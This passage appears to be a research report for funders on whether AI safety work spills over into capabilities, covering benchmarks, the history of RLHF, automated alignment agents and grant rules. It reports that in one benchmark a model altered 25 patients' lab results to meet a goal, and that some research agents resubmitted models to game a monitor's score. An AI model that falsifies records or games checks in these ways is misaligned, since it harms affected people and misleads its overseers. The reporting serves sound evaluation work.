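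Some agent benchmarks can also give incapable models good safety scores. AgentHarm measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, so an agent that tries and fails gets a good score. Of the 18 models, Llama-3.1-8B had the best AgentHarm score and the second-lowest GPQA score. On R-Judge, where models label records of agents' actions as safe or unsafe, a model that always answered "unsafe" would have scored 0.69 on the official measure, higher than five of the 21 real models.

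Li, Fung and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, come closer to testing whether agents respect the limits people set for them. In one of their 40 scenarios, an agent must invite 50 eligible patients to join a clinical trial, but only 30 qualify. The agent can edit the records, and one model changed the laboratory results of the other 25 patients so they would qualify. Across 12 models, the share of runs with a serious violation ranged from zero for Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.8% for Grok 4.20.

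Larger models did not consistently break fewer rules. The larger of OpenAI's two open models broke the rules more often than the smaller one (36% against 29%), while the larger Qwen model broke them less often (29% against 44%). Li and colleagues also compared models with their predecessors and found that violations had risen in four product families and fallen in five. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), a review of 40 benchmarks, notes that several benchmark designers found more capable models easier to attack or more likely to misbehave, but it did not check those reports independently.

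The developer seems to matter more consistently than model size. After Wang and colleagues adjusted for capability, differences between developers accounted for roughly a third of the remaining variation in blackmail and leaking, and more than half of the variation in resistance to jailbreaks. These estimates are rough because there were only a few models per developer, and they don't identify which choices made the difference. But they suggest that developers can make similarly capable models more or less safe, so safety research can bring improvements that scaling doesn't. Of the 40 agent benchmarks in the 2026 review, 24 measure only safety, so a funder will often need extra tests to find out whether a safety improvement reduced a model's useful work or also made it more capable.

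## Safety methods that made models more capable

Records that connect a particular piece of safety research to a later product can sometimes show whether the research made models more useful, which benchmark scores can't. The usual example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which researchers developed as a step towards safer AI and OpenAI later used to train ChatGPT.

### From video games to ChatGPT

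Reinforcement learning trains a system to earn a high score. Video games keep score, but nobody can write a formula for a helpful answer. People can usually tell which of two answers is better, though, so in RLHF a person compares pairs of outputs, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which one the person will prefer. The original system then trains to earn high scores from the reward model.

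If the reward model gives output A a score of *a* and output B a score of *b*, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 1/(1 + exp(*b* − *a*)). With scores of 2 and 1, that is about 73%. If people actually choose A 95% of the time, training widens the gap between the scores to about 3.

Paul Christiano began writing about training AI on human judgments in 2015 and joined OpenAI in 2017. At the time, most machine-learning researchers he spoke to thought the approach was too expensive. He and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind tested it on simulated robots and Atari games in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017). Five thousand human comparisons took about five hours, which would cost about $36 at the American minimum wage.

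Christiano wanted RLHF mainly as a foundation for more ambitious methods such as debate, in which AI systems argue in front of a human judge. Those methods also have to learn from expensive human judgments. OpenAI and DeepMind paid for the 2017 work themselves, although OpenAI was then a non-profit and received a large philanthropic grant that year.

An early attempt to apply the method to language models in mid-2017 wasn't promising enough to scale up. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving started a larger team at OpenAI, which finished its first language-model project in 2019. Christiano took over when Irving left for DeepMind, and after another round of improvements the method seemed ready for commercial use. Some team members then began applying it to OpenAI's products.

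*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes InstructGPT, a family of models trained with this method, and cites the 2017 paper as its source. The people OpenAI hired to compare answers preferred those of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. They preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples.

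Under the reward-model formula, an 85% preference corresponds to a score gap of 1.73 and a 71% preference to a gap of 0.90. If people's preferences were consistent across comparisons, better prompting closed roughly half the gap without any training. RLHF mostly taught InstructGPT to use what it already knew in the way a customer wanted, so its advantage doesn't mean that it knew more than GPT-3. But a small model that replaces a large one is still a capability gain, because it does the same job more cheaply.

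ChatGPT followed on 30 November 2022. OpenAI said it had trained the chatbot with the same methods as InstructGPT, apart from small differences in data collection. Two months later, the bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users. ChatGPT's origins in a safety project are therefore well documented, but people disagree about whether it would have arrived at about the same time without that project.

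### How much sooner it arrived

In early 2023 Christiano defended his work against the charge that it had done more harm than good. He argued that RLHF wasn't yet very important to AI companies' revenue, because training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well, and that companies would have adopted RLHF anyway as it became more valuable. He guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent during those years and brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

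Christiano also thought that holding RLHF back would have had drawbacks, because people would have underestimated language models for longer and progress would have been more abrupt once they found out. He expects most useful safety work to happen on systems that are close to being dangerous, and researchers can't study how RLHF fails until someone has built it.

One critic replied that RLHF was almost the only important difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. The critic guessed that ChatGPT had done as much for capabilities as an extra $10bn of investment, by starting a race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's value, and that RLHF deserved at least half the credit. The critic argued that imitation learning would have been a poor substitute because it gives developers less control over what a chatbot refuses to say, and controversial remarks had been the biggest problem with earlier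 chatbots.

Christiano thought other changes mattered more. ChatGPT was a conversational assistant that anyone could easily use, whereas OpenAI had aimed its earlier models at software developers. The underlying model had also improved a great deal since GPT-3. Most people hadn't noticed, and he expected them to find out soon anyway, probably when GPT-4 came out.

The two then tried to agree on the size of the effect. The critic put total AI investment in 2023 at $200bn to $500bn, so $10bn was 2% to 5% of it. Christiano estimated that an increase of that size would bring artificial general intelligence (AGI) forward by one or two weeks, and that ChatGPT's release as a whole had brought it forward by one to four weeks. The critic thought money prompted by ChatGPT was three to five times as likely to speed up AGI as other AI investment, which by itself would raise one or two weeks to between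 three and ten. After allowing for a small chance that ChatGPT had greatly intensified the race, the critic arrived at 8 to 16 weeks. If RLHF was responsible for half of that, its share would be four to eight weeks.

Both estimates are guesses, and Christiano was judging his own work, but they show that the disagreement is narrower than it sounds. Both sides estimate the effect in weeks, which is small compared with the five years between the 2017 paper and ChatGPT. But a delay of even a few weeks across the whole industry would be worth a lot to a safety funder.

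OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 on human-written examples and highly rated model answers, and text-davinci-003 with RLHF, so comparing them is a partial test of what RLHF adds. Christiano cited side-by-side comparisons that found real but modest differences. The test is imperfect because the two models may have had different training data. It also measures ordinary answers, whereas a company deciding whether to release a chatbot worries about the worst ones.

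In February 2023, Microsoft's new Bing chatbot became known for hostile replies. The critic took it as an example of what happens without RLHF, but that was speculation about how Microsoft had trained it. Others in the discussion thought the chatbot had simply been trained poorly, because it repeated itself in a way that text-davinci-002 did not.

It's also hard to know whether other companies would have developed RLHF. The critic said that no other lab focused on capabilities had built its own RLHF system before ChatGPT, except Anthropic, which shared many of the same people. DeepMind published Sparrow, a chatbot trained with human feedback, in September 2022, but Irving was one of its authors, so it is weak evidence that another company would have developed RLHF independently.

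The idea behind RLHF was already available. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* cites a formal framework for learning from preferences published in 2012. Christiano also argued that John Schulman, whose team he believed had built ChatGPT, would have found RLHF or something equally good. The critic replied that Schulman was partly motivated by safety too and might have avoided the work if someone had convinced him that it would speed up commercialisation.

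The five-year gap overstates how much earlier the method became useful, because no language model before GPT-3 in 2020 was good enough for RLHF to turn it into a popular product. The relevant delay is the time a company with a model like GPT-3 would have needed to develop the method from scratch or find a cruder substitute, which could have been a few months or a couple of years.

Another commenter argued that if companies would have developed RLHF anyway, Christiano's work had no safety benefit either. Christiano replied that in most of science, the main effect of any work is to make things happen sooner. This is a reasonable answer, but having RLHF sooner benefits product teams as well as safety researchers.

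Christiano conceded that safety researchers got less from the head start than he had hoped. He had expected debate and related methods to start working on fairly small language models, but they needed models about a hundred times larger. Researchers could have waited for companies to develop RLHF and meanwhile worked on problems that small models could help with. RLHF was commercially useful right away, though, because it worked well on the models OpenAI already had.

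### Graded reasoning and induction heads

In May 2023 OpenAI's *Let's Verify Step by Step* compared two ways of training a reward model to judge solutions to maths problems. Outcome supervision gives feedback only on the final answer. Process supervision gives feedback on each step, so the reward model can learn to penalise a solution that reaches the correct answer through two errors that cancel out. The safety argument is that a system rewarded for sound reasoning is easier for people to follow and has less incentive to take hidden shortcuts.

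The researchers collected about 800,000 human judgments of individual steps. They had a language model write many solutions to each problem and used each reward model to pick the best one. The process-supervised reward model picked a correct solution for 78% of the problems, compared with 72% for the outcome-supervised one. OpenAI paid for the research, and a method with a safety purpose made its model better at maths.

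The link to later products is much weaker. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, reasons at length before answering, but OpenAI hasn't said whether it trained o1 on step-by-step grades. In January 2025, DeepSeek listed process reward models, which grade each step, among the approaches that had not worked for its R1 model. DeepMind had compared process and outcome supervision in 2022, before OpenAI's paper, so the idea didn't depend on one team.

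Interpretability, the study of how a model works internally, is a different kind of example. In 2022 Anthropic described induction heads, parts of a language model that continue repeated patterns. If "Harry Potter" appears in a text and "Harry" appears again later, an induction head uses the first occurrence to raise the probability that the next word is "Potter". Anthropic studies interpretability to find out what models are doing and whether it is dangerous.

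Standard language models find such patterns through attention, which compares every word with every earlier word and so takes a lot of computation for long texts. In late 2022, researchers at Stanford and elsewhere who were looking for designs that needed less computation tested candidates on small artificial tasks, including one based on induction heads. Existing alternatives to attention did badly, so the researchers designed a new layer, H3, to fix the weakness. Hyena, which many of the same researchers published in early 2023, cited the interpretability work and used similar tests.

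The influence is therefore documented, but there is no record of its commercial importance. No major developer has said that its chatbot runs on Hyena, and the best-known use of a related design is a model of DNA. The researchers could also have discovered the weakness without Anthropic's work, because tests of a network's ability to recall earlier items had existed for years. Anthropic probably contributed by suggesting which kind of recall matters in a language model.

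In both cases, developers rather than outside funders paid for the safety research and published it, and in the Hyena case academics used an idea from it. Outside funders also risk making models more capable when they pay for published work, and they have less control over how the results are used.

### Agents that do alignment research

RLHF is part of post-training, the stage in which developers shape the behaviour of a model that has already learned from a large amount of text. AI agents can now do some of this work, both to make models safer and to make them more capable.

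Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) describes an experiment in which nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 looked for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's guidance. OpenAI's Superalignment team had worked on the same problem in 2023. A method's score was the share it closed of the gap between the weak model's performance and the strong model's best possible performance. Two human researchers spent a week on methods from earlier research and closed 23% of the gap. The agents closed 97%, at a total cost of about $18,000, but their best method gave no significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system.

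In August, a larger study by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, had Claude Opus 4.8 work on ten problems, including deception, jailbreaks and sycophancy. Five agents worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, wrote a short paper proposing a method, and submitted its code to a monitoring model for approval. The agent then trained a small target model, with 2 to 7 billion parameters, for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program scored the result, and the agents shared what they learned on a forum.

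The score combined three to five safety benchmarks. For each benchmark, the researchers measured the share of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score that the method closed, then took the geometric mean of those shares. If a method closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and 10% on a third, the ordinary average is 57%, but the geometric mean is the cube root of 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.1, or 40%. A method scores zero if it fails to improve on any one of the benchmarks, so an agent can't succeed by fixing a single test.

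According to Anthropic, the best methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap. For all ten problems, they also improved scores on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the gains persisted on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. The monitor rejected methods that copied a stronger model's behaviour or used benchmark data.

The researchers also asked 28 people with experience in AI safety to propose methods, giving each up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven problems that people worked on, after an average of 6.4 hours. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap, while six people's proposals closed an average of 20%. But Anthropic reports that the agents' best method was only about 20% better than the best human one.

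The comparison favours the agents in other ways. The people couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts, some of which probably scored well by luck. Chen and colleagues therefore see the result as evidence that agents can supply promising methods for people to refine.

Each agent cost about $4 an hour to run. Five agents working for the full 48 hours therefore cost at most $960, not counting the chips that trained the target models, compared with $1,200 for eight hours of one person's work. Giving the agents a human idea to start from didn't improve their results.

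In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 that had not had most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours it found roughly 2,400 training examples that closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released model. Anthropic calculates that this was about 15,000 times more efficient than its normal procedure. But the final score came from the same automated audit that Sonnet 5 was optimising for, and the audit covered only the ten chosen problems.

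The monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most cases the agent resubmitted the same model, hoping to get a higher score by chance. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave the second version of the paper a more modest title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. The new title fits the evidence because the method needs benchmarks that already measure the problem.

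### What carries over to capability research

The same kind of agent can also work on capabilities. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested this and was published in March, before the August study.

| | August alignment study | PostTrainBench |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's goal | Reduce one alignment failure | Raise one score, such as maths or coding |
| Models the agent trains | 2 to 7 billion parameters | 1.7 to 4 billion parameters |
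| Computing budget | About 30 minutes on one H200 chip per method | 10 hours on one H100 chip in total |
| Main rules | No benchmark data, no copying from stronger models, no loss of general capability | No test data, no swapping in another model |

Agents in either setting have to find data, write training code, work out why a run failed and decide what to try next, and the settings differ mostly in how the agents are scored. The best agent in March averaged 23.2% on PostTrainBench, compared with 7.5% for the untrained models and 51.1% for versions trained by their developers.

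Agents get better results with better supporting software. *AutoTrainess* (2026) gave agents ready-made procedures for planning, preparing data, training and evaluation, and they consistently did better on PostTrainBench than agents with only a command line. Anthropic has published the software from its August study, which includes a shared forum and a literature review. In tests on sycophancy, agents closed 23% of the gap with the forum and 17% without it, and 29% with the literature review and 21% without it. Each result comes from a single run. Neither the forum nor the literature review is specific to safety.

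The fixes the agents discovered are much less likely to spill over into capabilities. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the target model on its own non-sycophantic answers, which probably does little to improve its maths. The study can't rule out spillover, though, because its capability check rejected methods that made a model worse at general knowledge, maths or following instructions, but accepted methods that made it better.

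Safety benchmarks can also become training material for agents that improve models. For *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo*, Gao, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 281 post-training tasks from research papers and from InspectAI, an evaluation platform that the UK AI Security Institute created. About 41 of the tasks (14.6%) were safety tasks, the second-largest category. The researchers, some of whom work at ByteDance, recorded frontier models working on post-training tasks and trained smaller models to imitate the best attempts.

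One of those smaller models raised its PostTrainBench score from 13.1 to 30.0, slightly above the 27.8 that GPT-5.5 scored in the same set-up. If each task contributed equally, the safety tasks would account for about 2.5 of the 17 points gained, but their true share could be larger or close to zero. Rank and colleagues had hoped their benchmark would help people track the automation of AI research and its risks. Within eight months, other researchers were using it to show how well they had automated AI research.

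Spillover from capabilities to safety is at least as important here. Claude Opus 4.8 can do some alignment research for a few dollars an hour, though Anthropic didn't build it specifically for that. Agents trained on RSI-Dojo's safety tasks may also become better at alignment work.

Even so, capability research may benefit more from the same agents. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment could improve more slowly than capability because feedback on capability is easier to get, and Anthropic's April report describes many alignment problems as "fuzzier". Suppose agents do any task with a clear score ten times faster, and that such tasks take up 90% of the time spent on capability research but only half of the time spent on alignment research. Capability research then takes 19% as long as before and alignment research takes 55%, which makes them about 5.3 and 1.8 times faster, respectively.

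A funder who pays for general research agents in the name of safety could therefore widen the gap. But companies are already building these agents for their own reasons, so a grant probably adds little to capability progress. Funding clear and trustworthy measures of alignment would help alignment research more, because agents could then speed up a larger share of it. In the example, raising that share from 50% to 70% would speed up alignment research 2.7 times instead of 1.8 times.

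### Where trained researchers go

Spillover also happens when people change jobs. RLHF spread partly because members of OpenAI's safety team began applying it to products and Irving took his experience to DeepMind. Most skills a safety researcher learns in post-training, such as preparing data and running large experiments, are useful to capability teams that can pay more than a non-profit.

The available figures suggest that few trainees move straight into capability work. In 2024, MATS, a grant-funded programme that pairs new safety researchers with experienced mentors, surveyed people from its first four rounds. Of the 72 who replied, 78% were doing alignment research, either in a job or independently, and one person (1.4%) was working on capabilities.

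However, fewer than half of the former participants replied, and people who had left safety research had less reason to reply. If a quarter of the 85 or so who didn't reply worked on capabilities, the share among all former participants would be about 14%. The answers also depend on how people label their own work, and the survey predates the rapid growth in agents and in developers' hiring.

The programme's effect on capability research depends on what the trainees would have done without it. If 14 of 100 trainees end up in capability research but 30 would have gone there otherwise, the programme has taken 16 people away from it, but if only five would have gone, it has added nine. Many applicants already have machine-learning skills and could get jobs at AI companies, so the programme could easily be drawing people away from capability work. MATS and its funders could test this by following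 applicants who narrowly missed a place, as Howell did with companies that narrowly missed a grant.

Trainees who stay in safety can also affect capabilities. A trainee who joins a developer's safety team works beside capability researchers, shares code with them and may solve a problem that was holding up a release. Surveys of job titles would not detect these effects.

### The projects nobody remembers

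A list of well-known cases like RLHF can't show how often safety research spills over into capabilities, because safety projects that had no effect on products rarely get written about. The list also misses small spillovers, such as a debugging tool that saves every capability team a few hours a week.

Average spillover could still be high if spillover is rare. Suppose a funder supports 100 projects at $1m each. Ninety-nine do nothing for capabilities, and one advances them as much as $500m of capability spending would have. On average, each dollar of safety funding has then produced $5 worth of capability progress. If companies would have made the same discovery six months later, the spillover is only the value of having it six months early, which might be a small fraction of the $500m.

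A funder could avoid choosing only famous cases by tracing a random sample of its old grants. But in this example, a sample of 20 projects would miss the important one 80% of the time, and the funder would wrongly conclude that its grants had no spillover. To be confident of finding it, the funder would have to trace nearly all of its grants. For any that mattered, it would still have to estimate how soon someone else would have done the same work.

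## What grant programmes record and require

A funder can trace its old grants only through what it asked recipients to do and report at the time. The funders of five programmes have published enough of their terms to compare. These range from grants that recipients can spend on anything to monthly payments that depend on progress reports.

### General support and a board seat

In 2017 Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, granted OpenAI $30m, or $10m a year for three years. According to Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI General Support* (2017), OpenAI had asked about money for safety research, but Open Philanthropy proposed general support, which OpenAI could spend on anything. Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and, with one other director, oversee the company's safety and governance work.

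General support has no stated purpose, so a grantee cannot divert it. When Open Philanthropy made such a grant to OpenAI, it knew that most of OpenAI's work was advancing the state of the art, and it expected the main benefit to come from the partnership. The grant's effect on the balance between safety and capabilities therefore depended on whether a board member could change how OpenAI divided its whole budget.

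Some invented figures illustrate how much the director had to achieve. Suppose OpenAI had $50m a year from other sources and put 20% of its budget into safety. An extra $10m, divided the same way, adds $2m to safety and $8m to capabilities. If the director persuades OpenAI to raise safety's share to 25%, safety and capabilities each gain $5m. At 30%, safety gains $8m and capabilities $2m.

A grant earmarked for safety would have appeared to support safety more directly, but OpenAI could have responded by cutting its own safety spending. A board seat gives a funder some influence over money it didn't provide.

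Open Philanthropy planned an informal review each year and a deeper one after three years to assess whether the partnership had concretely changed what OpenAI did. This is hard to judge because people close to the funder were already working on alignment inside OpenAI, so some of what followed would probably have happened without the grant. Open Philanthropy disclosed that Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, both then researchers at OpenAI, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

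### Cash, chips and model access for outsiders

In late 2023 OpenAI's *Superalignment Fast Grants* announced $10m in grants, in partnership with Eric Schmidt, for academic laboratories, non-profits and individual researchers. Grants ran from $100,000 to $2m. Graduate students could get a one-year fellowship of $150,000, half as a stipend and half for compute and research costs. Applicants needed no experience in alignment, so the programme could bring new people into the field as well as fund those already in it.

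According to a comment on the forum post *OpenAI's Superalignment team has opened Fast Grants*, at least half the money came from Schmidt Futures, another of Schmidt's philanthropic organisations. If so, OpenAI paid at most $5m. OpenAI described the grants as part of its Superalignment project. Former staff have said that the project's own researchers were short of compute, and OpenAI didn't say whether its contribution came out of that team's budget.

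Schmidt Sciences lists 27 projects in its first safety programme, with compute from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit, and model access from OpenAI. Observer reported grants of up to $500,000. All three organisations can therefore count the same project as a result of their own support. One grantee, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on OpenAI's board. The budget models assume that a developer knows about outside safety work when it sets its own spending, and in this case one of OpenAI's directors was doing some of that work.

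Schmidt Sciences' *Science of Trustworthy AI Program Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) describes a programme that offers up to $5m per project. Schmidt Sciences prefers to give the money as a gift with a simple letter rather than through a contract. It pays one year at a time and renews the funding if the yearly narrative and financial reports show progress. Companies can take part but can't lead a project. At most 10% of an award can go towards overheads. Recipients can pass money on to other institutions but must check how those institutions use it.

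The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) attaches more conditions to its Alignment Project, which launched in July 2025 with £15m and had £27m by February 2026. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the institute received more than 800 applications from 42 countries, shortlisted 101 and chose 60. If the whole £27m went to those 60, the average grant would be £450,000.

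UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) sets out the grant terms. The institute normally pays monthly in arrears, after recipients report on agreed milestones. It can ask for part of the money back if a project isn't completed. Recipients must declare any co-funding and usually have a monthly call with an institute researcher.

Payment in arrears makes misuse harder, but it favours a university that can wait for its money over a two-person group that can't. Howell found that energy grants helped companies short of cash the most, so paying in arrears may steer money away from the recipients who would add the most. UK AISI can make one payment in advance in exceptional cases, but this helps small groups only if they know to ask.

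### When the donor is a developer

OpenAI gave $7.5m, about £5.6m, to the Alignment Project in February 2026. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says the money lets the fund support more already vetted projects and doesn't influence which ones it picks. Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost* quotes Mia Glaese, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, as saying the support "complements our internal alignment work".

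Both statements could be true without the money being new. The fund had 101 full proposals, so it had projects to spend extra money on. But the effect on total funding also depends on what OpenAI would otherwise have done with the $7.5m.

| Where OpenAI's $7.5m came from | OpenAI's internal safety work | Outside safety work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its general budget | 0 | +$7.5m | +$7.5m |
| Its own alignment budget | −$7.5m | +$7.5m | 0 |
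| Money it would have given to other outside safety researchers | 0 | 0 | 0 |

OpenAI hasn't published which of these applies, and its accounts probably wouldn't show it either. Anthropic's safety compute probably costs $540m to $1.1bn a year, and $7.5m is about 1% of a budget that size.

The case in the second row may still be worthwhile. OpenAI argues that developers are best placed to do research that needs frontier models and a lot of compute, while independent teams can test ideas that don't fit a company's plans. Moving $7.5m from the first kind of research to the second doesn't increase the total, but it might improve the mix, and it gives the work to people who don't answer to OpenAI.

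Judging the donation by the average grant also overstates what it bought. £5.6m pays for about 12 projects at £450,000 each. If the fund would have supported its 48 top-ranked projects anyway, OpenAI's money paid for the 12 that reviewers ranked lowest among the winners. They may still be good projects, because reviewers' rankings are rough.

The same uncertainty affects a growing share of outside funding. The University at Albany's *Schmidt Sciences and Others* lists Google DeepMind as a joint funder of a 2026 call for research on the safety of interacting AI agents. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI also paid into the AI Safety Fund, alongside several philanthropies. An independent institute ran that fund until June 2025, when the institute announced that it was winding down. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* explains that the companies' industry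 body has managed the fund since then. A simple remedy would be for each company to publish its internal safety spending, on one fixed definition, for the years before and after a donation.

### Why chips are easier to divert than people

GPU-hours and API credits (prepaid use of a developer's model over the internet) are as useful for improving a coding model as for studying deception. A laboratory can switch either to another project within minutes without telling anyone.

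Specialists are harder to move from safety to capabilities research than machine-learning engineers, whose skills serve both. The Alignment Project funds work in complexity theory and economics, and a complexity theorist can't quickly switch to speeding up model training. The theorist might also refuse, and colleagues would notice the change. AI research agents are the easiest to redirect because they can take on a new task immediately, but they can also leave a complete record of their instructions and actions, which no human researcher does.

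What a funder can verify depends on who runs the computing cluster. The operator can log who ran each job, on how many chips and for how long, but the log doesn't show the job's purpose. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests can take the same number of hours as training the same model to write better code, and only the training data would differ.

A developer that donates API credits could learn more, because it receives the text of every request. But researchers looking for faults in the developer's model may not want the developer to read their unpublished work. An independent auditor could read a sample instead. If a project diverted 20 of its 200 jobs, an auditor who inspected ten jobs at random would have about a 66% chance of finding at least one diverted job, assuming diversion is obvious on inspection.

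The CAIS cluster has 256 A100 chips, which researchers use free of charge. Researchers can use them only for projects that CAIS staff have approved, and the lead researcher can add up to four collaborators without further approval. CAIS asks for a research update three times a year and suspends anyone it finds working outside the approved scope. A single job can't run for more than 48 hours without special permission.

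The 48-hour time limit does little to prevent capability work. It makes a long training run awkward, but the agents in PostTrainBench raised models' scores with ten hours on one newer chip, and the same work would fit within the limit even on a slower A100. Projects with full access to the cluster also have no limit on GPU-hours, so a team that diverts compute to capability work loses little, while other safety researchers wait longer in the queue. A cap would give teams a reason not to do this, because the diverted hours would come out of their approved projects, but it would also stop good projects that need more compute than expected.

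Usage logs can't detect fungibility. Suppose a laboratory planned to spend $50,000 of its own money on API access for safety work and another $50,000 for capability work. It receives $50,000 of credits for safety work and uses them all as promised, then moves the $50,000 it had set aside for safety to capability work. The logs show full compliance, even though the credits have doubled the laboratory's capability spending and added nothing to its safety spending.

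The British rules come closest to addressing this. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Cost Guidance* excludes activities that another source already fully funds. Recipients need a full audit trail for staff time, while cloud computing only has to be essential to the research and in proportion to the project's length. Equipment must be in use for the project more than 50% of the time, so a team could buy a server with the grant and use it for something else almost half the time without breaking the rules.

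### Screening projects for spillover

Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika proposed a way to look for capability spillover in individual projects. Their *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* includes the X-Risk Sheet, a form that researchers fill in about their own papers. Its questions include whether the work improves safety more than it improves general capabilities, whether it advances tasks that capability researchers already study, and whether its safety benefit comes from a capability gain.

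Hendrycks co-founded CAIS, and the cluster's rules apply much the same test. CAIS refuses work that improves general capabilities, including work that improves safety only by improving those capabilities. General capabilities include accuracy on typical tasks, reasoning on typical problems, and making sequences of decisions in typical environments.

Under this test, CAIS would probably have refused the 2017 paper on learning from human preferences, because it trained systems to play Atari games and control simulated robots, which are sequences of decisions in typical environments. That would have blocked the best-known case of spillover, but also a method that Christiano saw as the foundation for later safety work. Anthropic's research on induction heads would have passed easily because it is about transparency, which CAIS is especially keen to support. Academics later used that research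 to design new kinds of language model.

The screen therefore catches work that directly makes a model more useful, but it is worse at catching work that helps someone else understand how to build one. It also depends on honest answers. Applicants have an incentive to understate the capability benefits, so a reviewer from outside the team should answer the questions too.

UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* lists five selection criteria: relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the team's ability to deliver the proposal. None of them covers capability spillover, but each funder in the coalition can add criteria, so some may check for it.

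One of the 60 winners shows why the check might matter. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are working on an optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters during training. With today's optimisers, it is hard to predict which of many possible solutions training will reach. Theirs follows a known probability distribution, which might let developers steer training towards aligned solutions. The project will also test whether a related change to the model's design speeds up training and improves performance.

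Any developer would want faster training. If the method cut costs by 1% for a company that spends $5bn a year on training, it would save $50m a year, many times the usual maximum grant of £1m. This is unlikely, since developers adopt few of the optimisers that academics propose. Predictable training could also be a large safety gain, so a reviewer could reasonably approve the project. But the reviewer should weigh the two effects explicitly, and the five criteria do not require this.

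### Spending floors and how to game them

None of the five programmes publishes a maintenance-of-effort condition, and none requires matching funds. Schmidt Sciences and UK AISI will both cover a project's full eligible cost. The most detailed proposal for a spending floor is *AI Security Tax Incentive*, published in March 2025 by Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group in Washington. It proposes a 25% tax credit for companies' spending on AI safety and security research. To qualify, a company would have to spend more on this research than it did the previous year, publish its findings, and keep a public policy on how it will manage risks as its models improve. The credit would expire after ten years.

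The proposal doesn't specify whether the credit covers all qualifying spending or only the increase. If it covers only the increase, a developer can earn credits by moving work from one year to the next, as in this invented example.

| Year | Steady spending | Credit | Alternating spending | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (first baseline) | $400m | | $400m | |
| 1 | $400m | $0 | $300m | $0 |
| 2 | $400m | $0 | $500m | $50m |
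| 3 | $400m | $0 | $300m | $0 |
| 4 | $400m | $0 | $500m | $50m |
| Total, years 1 to 4 | $1,600m | $0 | $1,600m | $100m |

The alternating developer does the same amount of safety research and collects $100m. It could collect more by cutting its spending in the year before the law takes effect.

An honest developer that is growing has the opposite problem. An extra dollar of safety research this year earns a credit of 25 cents, but it also raises next year's baseline by a dollar, which reduces next year's credit by 25 cents. At an interest rate of 10%, that loss is worth 22.7 cents today, so the real subsidy is about 2.3 cents per dollar. In the credit's final year, there is no later baseline to raise and the full 25 cents applies, so developers would have a reason to delay projects until then.

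A growing developer would still collect large credits. If its safety spending was going to rise from $400m to $600m anyway, it would receive $50m for the increase.

If the credit covers all spending once a company passes its baseline, the incentive to cheat is much larger. A developer with a $400m baseline receives nothing if it spends $400m and about $100m if it spends $401m. Relabelling $1m of product work as safety research would be enough to get the credit, much as Chinese companies relabelled costs to reach a tax threshold.

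The definition of qualifying research makes relabelling easier. It covers eight areas, including data privacy, bias and how people work with AI, and ordinary product teams already do a lot of work in those three. In the earlier example, a developer's safety total rose from $200m to $900m only because it began to count evaluations, monitoring and security. A credit on the increase would pay it $175m for no new work. The tax authorities could prevent this by recalculating last year's figure with this year's definition, but they would need to keep the detailed records, not just the total.

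A fixed dollar baseline would remove the penalty on next year's credit, but it would soon be far too low for a fast-growing company. A baseline set as a share of research spending would work better for such companies. Suppose a developer spends $400m of an $8bn research budget on safety, or 5%. The next year its research budget is $12bn and it spends $500m on safety. With a fixed baseline of $400m, it would receive credit for the extra $100m even though safety's share had fallen to 4.2%. With a 5% baseline, it would receive nothing until it spent more than $600m. The company could still lower its baseline by classifying some capability research as product development, so auditors would have to check total research spending as well as safety spending.

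### Work that developers leave to others, and work nobody publishes

In practice, the Alignment Project applies one safeguard by funding work that developers are less likely to do. Much of its portfolio is in fields such as complexity theory, game theory and cognitive science. OpenAI's account of its donation supports this choice, since it describes conceptual and theoretical research as work that can thrive outside developers. But a company would give the same description whether it had never intended to do theory or had dropped the work because others were now paying for it, and only its earlier hiring and publications could show which was true.

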